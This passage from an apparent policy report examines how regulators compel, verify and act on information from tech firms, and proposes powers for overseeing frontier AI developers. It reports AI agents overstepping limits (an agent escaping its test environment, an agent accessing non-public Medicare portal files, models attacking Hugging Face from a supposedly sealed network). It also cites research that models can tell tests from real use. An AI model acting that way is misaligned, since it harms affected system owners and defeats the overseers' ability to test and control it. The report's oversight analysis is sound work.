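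The companies asked the High Court to strike down the notices. X said its notice was the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator and that complying would cost millions of pounds (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, 2026). The court ruled for Ofcom on 30 October, in what *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom* (Hudson, 2026) described as the first legal test of the power.

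The companies' argument about Ofcom's powers relied on the sound principle that a public body may not use a general power to get around the safeguards attached to a more specific one. The Act has a separate scheme for transparency reports, which covers less information and could not start before June 2026. The companies argued that Ofcom had used section 100 to get more data sooner. The court found that the two powers served different purposes. Transparency reports are meant for the public, while Ofcom wanted the data it requested in the notices for its own work and might not be allowed to publish it. The judges thought this part of the case too weak for a full hearing, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026).

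TikTok also argued that Ofcom had made up its mind in advance. TikTok said Ofcom had wanted an in-house database of platform data since at least late 2024 and had then looked for a legal reason to build one. The court asked whether a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility that Ofcom's mind was closed. It accepted that Ofcom had probably wanted the data for some time, but that did not mean Ofcom had already decided to take it, and Ofcom had consulted before sending the final notices. The court also rejected the companies' argument that the demands were disproportionate.

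The ruling came about eight months after the notices, which was quick compared with the Australian case. The drafting of section 100 may be part of the reason. It covers so much that the companies had to challenge Ofcom's motives and the size of the task, and courts tend to give a regulator some latitude on both. The dispute may continue, since TikTok said it was considering the judgment. Meta maintained that gathering information on this scale goes beyond what is necessary.

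Ofcom's fines for ignoring information requests have been small. On 4 September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request. Ignoring the request did not hide the breach, because anyone who opened the site could see that it did not check ages. Outsiders cannot see an AI developer's internal tests. If an honest answer would reveal a breach that the regulator could not otherwise find, a developer facing fines of these sizes would pay less by not answering.

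Fines can be larger when a company answers badly. Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta's compliance with statutory requests for information* (2026) reports that the regulator fined Meta £450,000 on 9 November for inaccurate answers to five questions about WhatsApp's business messaging. Ofcom had asked the questions in notices sent under telecoms law in 2024 and 2025. The fine would have been £600,000, but Meta got a 25% discount for admitting liability and settling. Ofcom complained that it had to spend extra staff time finding the errors and verifying the data, work that a smaller regulator might not have managed.

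### The FTC's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI

American regulators have already put compulsory questions to frontier AI developers. In June 2026 several states subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT's users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). The FTC began its own investigation of AI companies that summer. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported the agency's confirmation the next day.

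Each of the FTC's demands ran to more than 50 pages, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It told Curi that people at other AI companies had received such demands, but did not name them (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, had warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

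eSafety asked companies for written answers, which their lawyers can spend five weeks wording, while the FTC asked for documents, many of which staff will have written for each other before any regulator was interested. An engineer's message sent the afternoon an agent escaped its test environment is likely to be franker than a paragraph the legal department wrote later. Testimony also lets an investigator ask a follow-up question immediately, whereas eSafety's follow-up with X took a letter and another month.

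The FTC's legal authority is narrower than its demands suggest. It can pursue practices that are unfair or deceptive to consumers, which explains its interest in marketing and privacy policies. If an unreleased model broke into another company's servers, no consumer would have bought the model, and the developer might have told the public nothing about it. The FTC could look for a general safety promise that the incident contradicted, but its case would be about the promise, with the break-in only as evidence. If a company refuses to comply with a demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it, which gives a well-funded company another chance to argue about the demand's scope.

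### Drafting the same power for AI developers

A law on frontier AI should take its basic power to ask questions from section 100, including the words about deciding whether to act. Companies and officials still disagree about when Europe's AI Act covers a model in testing. A supervisor often needs a developer's answers to find out whether the law covers that developer, so it should not be limited to questioning those already known to be covered. Tying the questions to a published list of expectations, as in Australia, would be riskier still, since nobody writing such a list in 2023 would have thought to include agents that break out of a test.

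The Australian form of question is worth copying. When each question starts with yes, no or a number, a missing answer is obvious, and eSafety needed only eight days to list what X had left out. A notice to an AI developer might ask:

- How many times between 1 July and 30 September did one of your AI agents enter a computer system without permission?
- For each case, when did it happen, when did your staff find out, and whom did you tell?
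- What records did you search to answer these questions, and which relevant records no longer exist?

The supervisor should be able to demand underlying documents along with answers. It should request them sparingly, because fifty pages of demands can produce more documents than a small office can read.

The limit on what a company is "capable" of answering needs more care for AI than it did for social media. Developers often do not know why a model behaved as it did, and a law that punished them for admitting this would encourage them to invent explanations. But the company should have to show that it cannot answer. The law could require it to state by the deadline, for each part it leaves blank, why it cannot answer, what it did to try, and when it expects to know more. An unexplained blank would then be a breach, regardless of what the company's engineers and databases could have provided.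 The law also has to specify which records a developer must keep, and for how long, or a company could make itself incapable of answering by deleting its logs.

Five weeks was a workable deadline for a questionnaire covering a year of Twitter's operations, even though X needed ten, but it would be far too long after an incident. Ofcom gave X four days to respond over Grok, and X met that deadline. An AI law could require the basic facts of a serious incident within three days and a full account within thirty, and let the supervisor set deadlines for routine questions. It should also state that a legal challenge does not suspend the duty to answer unless a judge orders otherwise. Eight months is not long for a High Court case, but a frontier developer can train and release a new model in that time.

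eSafety won on the merger because Nevada law happened to pass Twitter's obligations to X Corp. An AI law should not depend on where a developer is incorporated. It could simply provide that an unanswered notice binds any company that takes over the business or the model. Even that may not be enough, because in this industry the people and the technology can move without a merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, and licensed its models, while Inflection carried on as a separate company. A notice about safety tests at the old firm would have stayed with a company that no longer employed the people who had run them. The clause should therefore also cover a company that acquires the right to use a model, at least for records that come with it, and it should oblige the original developer to keep copies.

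A daily penalty suits late answers because the pressure grows until the company responds. eSafety used a daily rate in its infringement notice, but A$16,500 a day was little for a company of X's size. A charge of 1% of X's average daily revenue in 2024 would have come to about A$99,000 a day, or A$3.7 million for the 37 days. The charge should keep accruing during a legal challenge if the company loses. That could deter companies from bringing reasonable cases, so a judge should be able to pause the charge when an argument has real merit. X's merger argument might well have qualified, since it took an appeal to settle. The law would also need a fixed minimum charge for developers with no sales.

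Developers will want to keep some answers secret, sometimes with good reason. When the Federal Court approved X's penalty, it sealed X's answers to eSafety because they described how X detects abuse material and could have helped people evade detection. eSafety did not object. An AI developer's answers might describe how to defeat a model's safeguards or where the company keeps its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The law could let a company mark such passages and give reasons for keeping them secret, and the supervisor would decide what to withhold from the public. The law should also let the supervisor share the withheld passages with other regulators and with the experts who run independent tests.

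Everything else should be open by default, because publicity helps get companies to change. eSafety named four companion apps and listed their failings, and by the time the report came out, the provider of each app had changed something or promised to. Ofcom won in the High Court partly because its law separated information that the supervisor wants for itself from reports that the public will read. The court's reasoning suggests writing separate clauses for the two.

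Secrecy can also protect the regulator. In January 2025 the head of the campaign group Clean Up the Internet asked Ofcom about its meetings with Meta and other large platforms. He worried that the companies had influenced its rules with arguments that nobody outside could challenge, according to *David Babbs v The Information Commissioner & Anor*. Ofcom refused, and *UK's Ofcom wins legal challenge over secrecy surrounding meetings with Big Tech* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that a judge upheld its reading of the Communications Act in March 2026. The group said it would appeal. A new law could avoid that dispute by requiring the AI supervisor to publish a list of its meetings with developers, including attendees and topics, while keeping technical details private.

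## Checking whether the answers are true

In November 2026, Julie Inman Grant marked ten years as Australia's eSafety Commissioner with a statement calling for online safety regulators to build the technical skills, and have the legal powers, to examine platforms and AI systems independently. She argued that a company's policies and assurances are not enough to show that its safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

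Inman Grant's office, eSafety, had relied on written questions for years. In July it published its third report on how large platforms deal with child sexual abuse, and found "significant gaps" at Apple, Meta, Google and others. People who extort money or images from children tend to reuse the same scripts. Software can recognise these scripts, but the companies made little use of such software, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech's response to child sexual abuse online*. Inman Grant told Cyber Daily that eSafety had discussed these issues with the companies for a decade and had pointed out the same failings in earlier reports.

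The questions did get companies to admit to gaps, but a company can only admit to a gap it knows about. It can also truthfully say that it uses detection software without revealing how much the software misses. eSafety has started to check companies' practices itself. It told Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, that it would test whether the company had carried out nine safety commitments, according to Inman Grant's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*.

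### How Facebook passed its checks

Facebook went through two sets of outside checks before the Cambridge Analytica scandal and did fairly well on both. The scandal concerned a personality quiz app built by Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University. About 270,000 people installed it, mostly in 2014. The app also collected data about their Facebook friends, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people and passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

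Ireland's data protection authority carried out the first check, a three-month audit of Facebook by people the company did not choose. In August 2011 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, had begun filing what became 22 complaints against Facebook's Irish company, one of them about apps. During the audit, the authority's staff visited Facebook's Dublin office, and a technical expert from University College Dublin tested how the site behaved.

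Their December 2011 report covered the feature that Kogan would later use. The auditors confirmed that an app could not take more data than a user's settings allowed, and could not override the settings of that user's friends. Both findings were probably right, but people who had never changed those settings were exposed to whatever apps their friends installed. The auditors asked Facebook to make the choice of settings easier to understand and warned against relying on developers to obey its rules. They returned in 2012 and found that Facebook had carried out most of their recommendations. Apps could still collect friends' data, however, and Facebook did not announce an end to that until April 2014, when it gave existing apps another year.

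The second check came from the FTC, which settled a case against Facebook in November 2011. The FTC had accused the company of telling users that apps could see only the data they needed, when the apps could see nearly all of a user's data. Facebook had also sold developers a "verified" badge and told users that it had checked the security of apps with the badge. According to the FTC, Facebook had checked those apps no more closely than any others.

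Under the settlement, Facebook had to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), though an FTC official had to approve the choice. PwC reported on three periods, ending in February 2013, 2015 and 2017, and each time concluded that the privacy controls were working well enough. Kogan's app collected its data during the second period. In December 2015, during the third, *The Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica was using Facebook data. Facebook removed the app and obtained written certificates from Kogan and Cambridge Analytica that they had deleted the data. In March 2018, journalists working with Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, reported that copies still existed, which Cambridge Analytica denied.

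PwC missed all this partly because it took Facebook's own description of its privacy controls and checked whether Facebook was operating them. It did this by interviewing staff, reading documents and sampling records. Megan Gray, a lawyer who studied such reports for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society in 2018, argued that they should not be called audits because they relied so heavily on what management asserted. This method is poor at detecting missing controls. The FTC later alleged that Facebook did not screen developers before giving them access to user data, and only had them accept its policies when they registered an app. An assessor could confirm that every developer had accepted the policies without learning what Kogan did afterwards.

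PwC did notice a related weakness in how Facebook shared user data with companies that made phones and other devices. In its first assessment, PwC looked at two of them, Microsoft and the maker of the BlackBerry. *The New York Times* reported in November 2018 that PwC had found only "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked how they used the data. PwC still passed the programme, and the public version of its report omitted the finding. The FTC received the assessments, so it shares some of the blame.

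In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and changed the rules for its assessor. Facebook still pays the assessor, but the FTC can now reject or remove it. The assessor must do independent sampling and testing and may not rely mainly on what management asserts.

The regulator should decide what question an assessor has to answer, whoever pays for the assessment. Facebook paid its assessor, and an assessor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be gentle. But the Irish auditors had no such incentive, and they still tested only whether a feature worked as Facebook had designed it, when the design was the problem.

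### Ways of looking for oneself

British and Australian law now offer several tools that depend less on a company's description of itself. Britain's are in the Online Safety Act 2023. Australia's are in a September draft, the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026). Parliament amended the bill before passing it in November, but the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) shows that the investigative powers, test accounts and researcher access were still in the bill when it reached the Senate. On the draft's timetable, they start a year after royal assent, so they are unlikely to start before the end of November 2027.

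| Tool | Where | Who does the checking | Warning the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert report | Britain | An expert whom Ofcom appoints or approves | A notice at the start |
| Watching a test | Britain | The company, with Ofcom watching remotely | At least 7 days |
| Inspection | Britain | Ofcom staff | At least 7 days, or 28 for a full audit; none with a court warrant |
| Questioning on oath | Australia (draft) | eSafety | Whatever the summons allows |
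| Test account | Australia (draft) | eSafety or an approved researcher | None |
| Data for researchers | Australia (draft) | University researchers | Depends on rules that ministers have yet to write |

Ofcom can require an expert report on a company only when it suspects a breach or wants to understand the risk of one. It either appoints the expert itself or tells the company to appoint one whom Ofcom has nominated or approved. The company pays the expert, as Facebook did, but Ofcom controls who does the work and what the report must cover. The company's staff must give the expert any reasonable help, and the report goes to Ofcom. British financial regulators have used a similar power over banks for many years.

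**Watching a test.** Ofcom can require a company to run a test or demonstration and let officials watch remotely in real time. For example, it could have a video platform open an account for a 13-year-old and show what the algorithm recommends over the next hour. This quickly shows officials how a system works, but the company runs the test and has a week to prepare, so it could rig the result. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. The cheating was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

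Officials can inspect a company by entering its offices, reading documents and looking at equipment, but they need to act quickly. On Monday 19 March 2018, Britain's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, announced that she would seek a warrant to search Cambridge Analytica's London office. Auditors hired by Facebook were already inside that evening, and left when Denham's office asked them to. A judge didn't grant the warrant until Friday, so the company had four days' warning of the search. Parliament strengthened the commissioner's powers later that year.

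A search is less useful against a frontier AI developer, because the evidence is mostly on servers that may be in another country. An official searching a London office would still need an employee to log in to those servers.

**Questioning on oath.** The Australian draft lets eSafety summon anyone it has reason to believe can give relevant information, and question them privately under oath. Refusing can mean up to 12 months in prison. People cannot refuse on the ground that an answer might incriminate them, but the answer generally cannot be used against them. The draft also addresses the argument X could have had with eSafety about what it was "capable" of answering. The commissioner must have reason to believe the person can help before issuing the notice, and failing to comply after that is a breach. The draft's rules for written transparency reports keep the old "capable" wording.

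**Test accounts.** The draft would let eSafety staff and approved researchers sign up to a service under a false name, which it calls a "sock puppet identity", to record what they see and test how the service responds. They could interact with real users only as much as needed to keep the service from closing the account. New Mexico's attorney general used the same method before suing Meta in 2023. Investigators opened accounts in the names of invented children and recorded the sexual content and advances that reached them.

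The draft's main legal change is to override a service's terms of use. Platforms have used those terms against researchers who study their services. In August 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting data on political advertising, and cited its privacy commitments to the FTC. The FTC replied that its order did not require the shutdown. AI developers also suspend users who try to get around a model's safeguards. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that developers should promise not to suspend users for honest safety research.

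eSafety, though apparently not the researchers, would have express permission to generate material with AI during a test. The permission stops where making or possessing the material is a crime. That rules out the most direct test of an image generator, which is to ask it for child abuse images and see what happens, unless the tester has some other legal defence. Britain ran into the same problem, and in November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised organisations carry out such tests. A law on AI would need a similar exception for biology and hacking.

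**Data for researchers.** Outsiders used to do some of this checking without special powers. In *Transparency is uncomfortable for big tech companies*, Inman Grant complained to iTnews that platforms were making themselves more opaque. Her example was Twitter's live feed of posts, which advocates, charities and small regulators can no longer use. She also called compelling transparency "a very labour-intensive process", so it matters that regulators are losing free help from outsiders.

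The Australian draft would let ministers require platforms to share data with approved researchers, but only with employees of Australian universities whose projects have ethics approval. Platforms could charge no more than the reasonable cost of giving access, and nobody could use the data for profit. The limits on access and use protect users, whose private messages might be in the data. Applied to AI, the same limits would exclude some of the people best able to help, because much of the expertise in testing frontier models is in small organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which are neither universities nor Australian.

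Of these tools, test accounts seem to be the best value for a small regulator. They are cheap, they need no cooperation, and the company cannot prepare for them. But they can only check what the company offers to the public. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the new Act also requires companies to write a risk assessment every year. eSafety will need ways to check those too. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* says the government considered occasional audits for this purpose.

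### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

A test shows only how a system behaves on the day of the test, so regulators depend on organisations to report accidents. The best-known reporting rule is in the GDPR. An organisation must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, if feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can report what it knows and send the rest later. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it does not report, so that the authority can check its decisions.

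Companies argue about when the 72 hours for reporting a breach start. In December 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a breach late. A bug had made some users' protected tweets public. A contractor received a report of the bug on 26 December 2018, and by 3 January Twitter's American company had recognised a possible data breach. Twitter's Irish company, which had the legal duty to report, said it learned of the bug on 7 January, and it told the commission the next day. The commission decided that the Irish company should have known by 3 January at the latest. A company could otherwise gain time by delaying news of a breach to its subsidiary.

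In the Medicare breach of June 2026, OpenAI's agent reached public and non-public files on the portal run by the agency Services Australia. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026), Albanese said the agent had obtained no personal details, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the information was aggregated and later became public. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to tell the government.

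Copying the GDPR rule would not have made OpenAI report sooner, because the rule covers personal data and these files apparently contained none. It also puts the duty to report on the organisation responsible for the data, which here was the victim, Services Australia. Lawmakers wrote the rule for cases like a hospital or shop losing its customers' records. When an AI agent breaks into a system, the company behind the agent may know the most about the break-in.

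Newer AI laws require developers to report incidents but define incidents differently. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it counts losing control of a model as an incident only if someone dies or is injured, so it probably would not have covered the Medicare breach. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. A New York law due to take effect in January 2027 sets a 72-hour deadline.

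Australia plans to penalise companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). According to EconoTimes, the review behind the plan went further and recommended mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions). That could catch problems before they hurt anyone, but it might also produce a flood of minor reports. Ireland's data protection authority received about 7,800 breach notifications in 2024, and roughly half concerned letters and emails sent to the wrong person. Similarly, an AI agent that deletes the wrong file on its developer's machine has misbehaved, but the government doesn't need a report of it within three days.

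The deadline could depend on whether an outsider is involved. If an agent gets into someone else's system, the developer would have 72 hours to tell both the regulator and the system's owner, even if it believed that nothing important was taken. It would log everything else and hand the log over each quarter. The rule should also define when the 72 hours start. If they start when an employee notices the event, a developer that seldom reads its agents' logs gets more time than a careful one. It would be better to start them when staff or monitoring software first flags the event, and to require a minimum level of monitoring.

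Even a prompt report is still only the developer's written account, and it may be wrong. A developer may honestly believe that its agent read three files when it read thirty. The regulator should therefore receive the agent's logs and compare them with the victim's, since the victim can often see which files left the system.

### What employees can say

Employees often know before anyone else that an official answer is misleading. Wylie's account of Cambridge Analytica did more to expose the case than three PwC assessments. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave American authorities and journalists thousands of pages of internal documents, including the company's research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. No regulator had known enough to request that research.

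The same evidence is harder to weigh when the company and the employee disagree and the documents stay secret. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. He said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

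Both sides could be describing the same messages. A developer needs rules about confidential information because a careless email could reveal how to defeat a safeguard. But outside testing depends on frank conversations with staff, and an employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs will probably say less to METR next time, whether or not the dismissals were fair. The public cannot settle the dispute without seeing what the three sent and what the rules allowed.

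Whistleblower law might not resolve this either. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. That list does not include private evaluators such as METR. The European AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, but an employee must first decide that something is wrong enough to report to the authorities, which is a much bigger step than answering an evaluator's question.

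Two additions would help. The law could treat an evaluator working under an agreement with the developer as a protected recipient of information relevant to the test. The regulator could also routinely interview safety staff it chooses, without their managers present. A power to question people on oath, like Australia's, suits these interviews well. Because employees would have to answer, the company would have less reason to treat their answers as disloyal. If OpenAI's supervisor had held such interviews every few months, it could also have compared the two accounts of October with what staff had said.

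### Checking a frontier model

A regulator of social media can learn a lot from a phone and a false name. With a frontier model, the same method shows whether the public version refuses dangerous requests. It does not show what the model could do if someone got past the refusals, or what the company's unreleased models can do. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that sending questions and reading answers is too little for a serious audit. A regulator would want at least the following:

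- the public version, through ordinary accounts that the developer cannot identify
- a version with the safeguards off, to measure what the model is able to do
- the most capable models that the company uses internally, before any release
- the model's working notes, where it reasons before answering, and the logs of what its agents have done
- permission to train the model further, because a short course of extra training can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss

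The regulator also needs to know that it tested the right model. When the test begins, the developer could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors could later compare this code with the fingerprint of the model in use.

Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that advanced models can often tell a test from real use, a difficulty with no real counterpart in the Facebook case. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the test, but a model may learn to do it without anyone at the company intending that. Good behaviour in the regulator's laboratory is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The best available answer is to combine laboratory tests with records of real work, as the researchers did when they took the Volkswagens out on the road. For a company's agents, that means letting the regulator pick its own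 sample of their logs.

All of this takes people who can build a test and notice when a result looks wrong. Under the Australian plan, the AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, speaking to Information Age, asked where those people were in the plan and how anyone would know they could do the job. Hiring them is expensive, but a regulator without them will end up asking the developer to explain its own test results, much as PwC began with Facebook's account of its own controls.

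It is usually safer for inspectors to test a model on the developer's computers than to give the government a copy of the weights, which thieves and foreign spies would want to steal. But the developer must not see the test questions, since it could train the next model to pass them. A sealed part of the developer's data centre, in which the company controls the model and the regulator controls the questions, would protect both. Some tests also need a classified setting, because a good question about nuclear weapons, for example, can itself be secret. In 2024 Anthropic let the US National Nuclear Security Administration test its Claude models in such a setting.

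Tests of hacking ability also need a network with no way out to the internet. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from a test network that OpenAI thought was sealed. A regulator running such tests would need to seal its network better, and would have to report any breach to itself.

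## Stopping harmful conduct before a case is finished

Italy's Garante took ten days to restrict ChatGPT and another nineteen months to decide that OpenAI had broken the law. The first order was an interim measure, which restrains conduct before a regulator or court reaches a final decision. It led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month. The final decision brought a €15 million fine, which a court later annulled.

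### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante learned of it from press reports, and on 30 March its president signed an order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. He used an emergency procedure, under which the order would lapse unless the full four-member board confirmed it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023). The board did so on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

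The order was about data, but ChatGPT cannot answer people in Italy without processing what they type. OpenAI blocked Italian users itself and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On 11 April the Garante set out the changes it wanted and agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI made them by the end of the month. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists most of what it had changed:

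- an online form for anyone who objected to OpenAI's use of their data
- a form that let European users keep their chats out of the training data
- a way to have inaccurate personal information erased
- a fuller privacy policy, which people could read before signing up

OpenAI also introduced an age check, though it relied on the date of birth that users typed in. According to ANSA (2023), OpenAI gave some of the new information to people outside Europe too. It made all these changes while it was shut out of Italy, which most likely explains the timing.

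Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) also credits Europe's regulators with pushing OpenAI to set up a European base. This claim is less certain, because OpenAI later told a Rome court that it created its Irish company on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, eventually lost its case against OpenAI because OpenAI had an Irish company. The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. Twenty days later, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised the Irish company as OpenAI's European base, which made the commission the lead authority. The Garante continued its case anyway, and in a decision dated 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and websites. It announced the fine on 20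 December.

The Garante found that OpenAI began training its models without identifying a legal basis, told people too little about the training, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach to the regulator and had never run the information campaign required by the April 2023 order.

OpenAI sued, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full sum. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision. The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that ended before the Irish regulator became the lead authority, and that it had passed the continuing ones to that regulator. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the lead authority if the company acquires a European base before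 the final decision. The judge added that the Garante's approach would force courts to study the violations in detail before they knew which authority could rule on them.

The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out that the court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). When the ruling came out, the Garante said it needed to see the court's reasoning before deciding whether to appeal.

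The ruling did not affect the March 2023 order. OpenAI had challenged only the fine and the campaign, and the judge listed urgent provisional measures among the exceptions to the lead authority's control. A national authority can therefore still act quickly against a company based elsewhere in the EU, but it will have trouble punishing that company afterwards.

Early in 2025 the Garante also restricted the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, which millions of people had downloaded within days, according to Garante Privacy (2026). The companies had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The restriction was still in force in March 2026. An order like this changes a product only if the company wants to return to the market. Otherwise it keeps the product out of that market but does not help people who use it elsewhere.

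### Two Irish cases about training data

In 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission got two companies to stop training AI on Europeans' posts without issuing an order against either.

Meta had announced that it would train its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. After talks with the commission, it agreed in June 2024 to pause the plan in Europe. The pause lasted almost a year, during which the commission obtained Opinion 28/2024. By the time Meta started training in May 2025, it had added clearer notices, better ways to object, steps to remove identifying details from the data, and filters on what the models produce. Cross-Border Data Forum wrote that the new conditions "bore little resemblance to its original proposal". That seems to overstate the change, since Meta still didn't ask for consent, and people who didn't want their posts used still had to object.

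In August 2024, after X had begun using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, Ireland's Data Protection Commission urgently applied to the Irish High Court to make it stop. Irish law allows such an application when the commission believes it must act urgently to protect people's rights. No lead authority had used such a power over AI before. Within days X undertook to suspend its use of the posts it had collected from 7 May to 1 August. In September it made the undertaking permanent, and the case ended.

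X's promise was stronger than Meta's pause because X gave it in court proceedings, while Meta could have ended the pause at any time. But X gave in quickly, so no judge decided how urgent a case has to be, and the next company can argue the point from the beginning.

Neither measure stopped the release of a model. Meta released Llama 3.1, its largest model to date, in July 2024, a month into the pause. xAI released Grok-2 in August, within a week of X's undertaking. The commission had asked only that some Europeans' posts be kept out of future training, and it achieved that. In February 2026 it opened a new inquiry into X over Grok, this time about the sexualised images, which brought its large-scale inquiries into X to five, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech*.

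### Ofcom's eleven months with Grok

Ofcom was as quick as the Garante at first, but by early December it still had not reached even a provisional decision.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom gives X until 9 January to explain itself |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 15 January | X says that it has stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people |
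| Week of 19 January | Ofcom sends X its first binding information requests in the case |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens its own investigation |
| 3 February | Ofcom says that it cannot investigate illegal images made in the standalone Grok service |
| 17 February | Ofcom announces an audit of X and Grok, using accounts that it controls |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows the case to illegal content and related complaints |
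| Early December | The case is still open |

The October update was mostly about pornography. Ofcom had found that, in some circumstances, accounts that had not passed an age check could still open pornographic posts on X. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case without deciding whether X had broken the rules. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

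X also blocked British users from viewing, making or sharing pornography in the Grok app, but they can get around the block with a VPN, which disguises their location (Punto Informatico, *Contenuti illegali su X*).

Ofcom ordered none of these changes. Its only binding demands were for information. Ofcom can fairly take credit for the age-check repair, which X made because Ofcom had found the fault. The January limits on Grok are harder to attribute to Ofcom. India's government had sent X a formal notice demanding action, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Indonesia and Malaysia had also temporarily blocked Grok a few days before X's announcement.

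The January limits also worked badly. In February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images in many cases, even when the user warned that the subject had not consented, according to a later Reuters report by Tabahriti. Ofcom's decision that month to run its own audit (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) was therefore sensible.

Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, cited X to MPs as a company that "has changed", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He also said that Ofcom had not known what Grok did until it investigated. That helps explain the delay, but a regulator that has to understand an AI system completely before acting will usually act late.

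A separate agreement with X shows why the wording of a commitment matters. In May, after what Ofcom (2026) called intensive engagement, X committed to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X met both targets in its first quarterly report in October, but Ofcom doubted that it was removing the illegal material effectively, and the same content seemed to be reappearing on the platform. The targets measure only how fast X reviews reports, so a quick review counts towards them even if the moderator wrongly leaves a terrorist video up.

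### Australia's under-16 rule

The rule requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and eSafety has so far enforced it by publishing its concerns and negotiating. Inman Grant told a Senate committee five months after it took effect that the number of under-16s with accounts had fallen by 37% by March. She listed faults that platforms had corrected since then:

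- One platform had let children retry its facial age test many times a day until it passed them. It stopped doing so.
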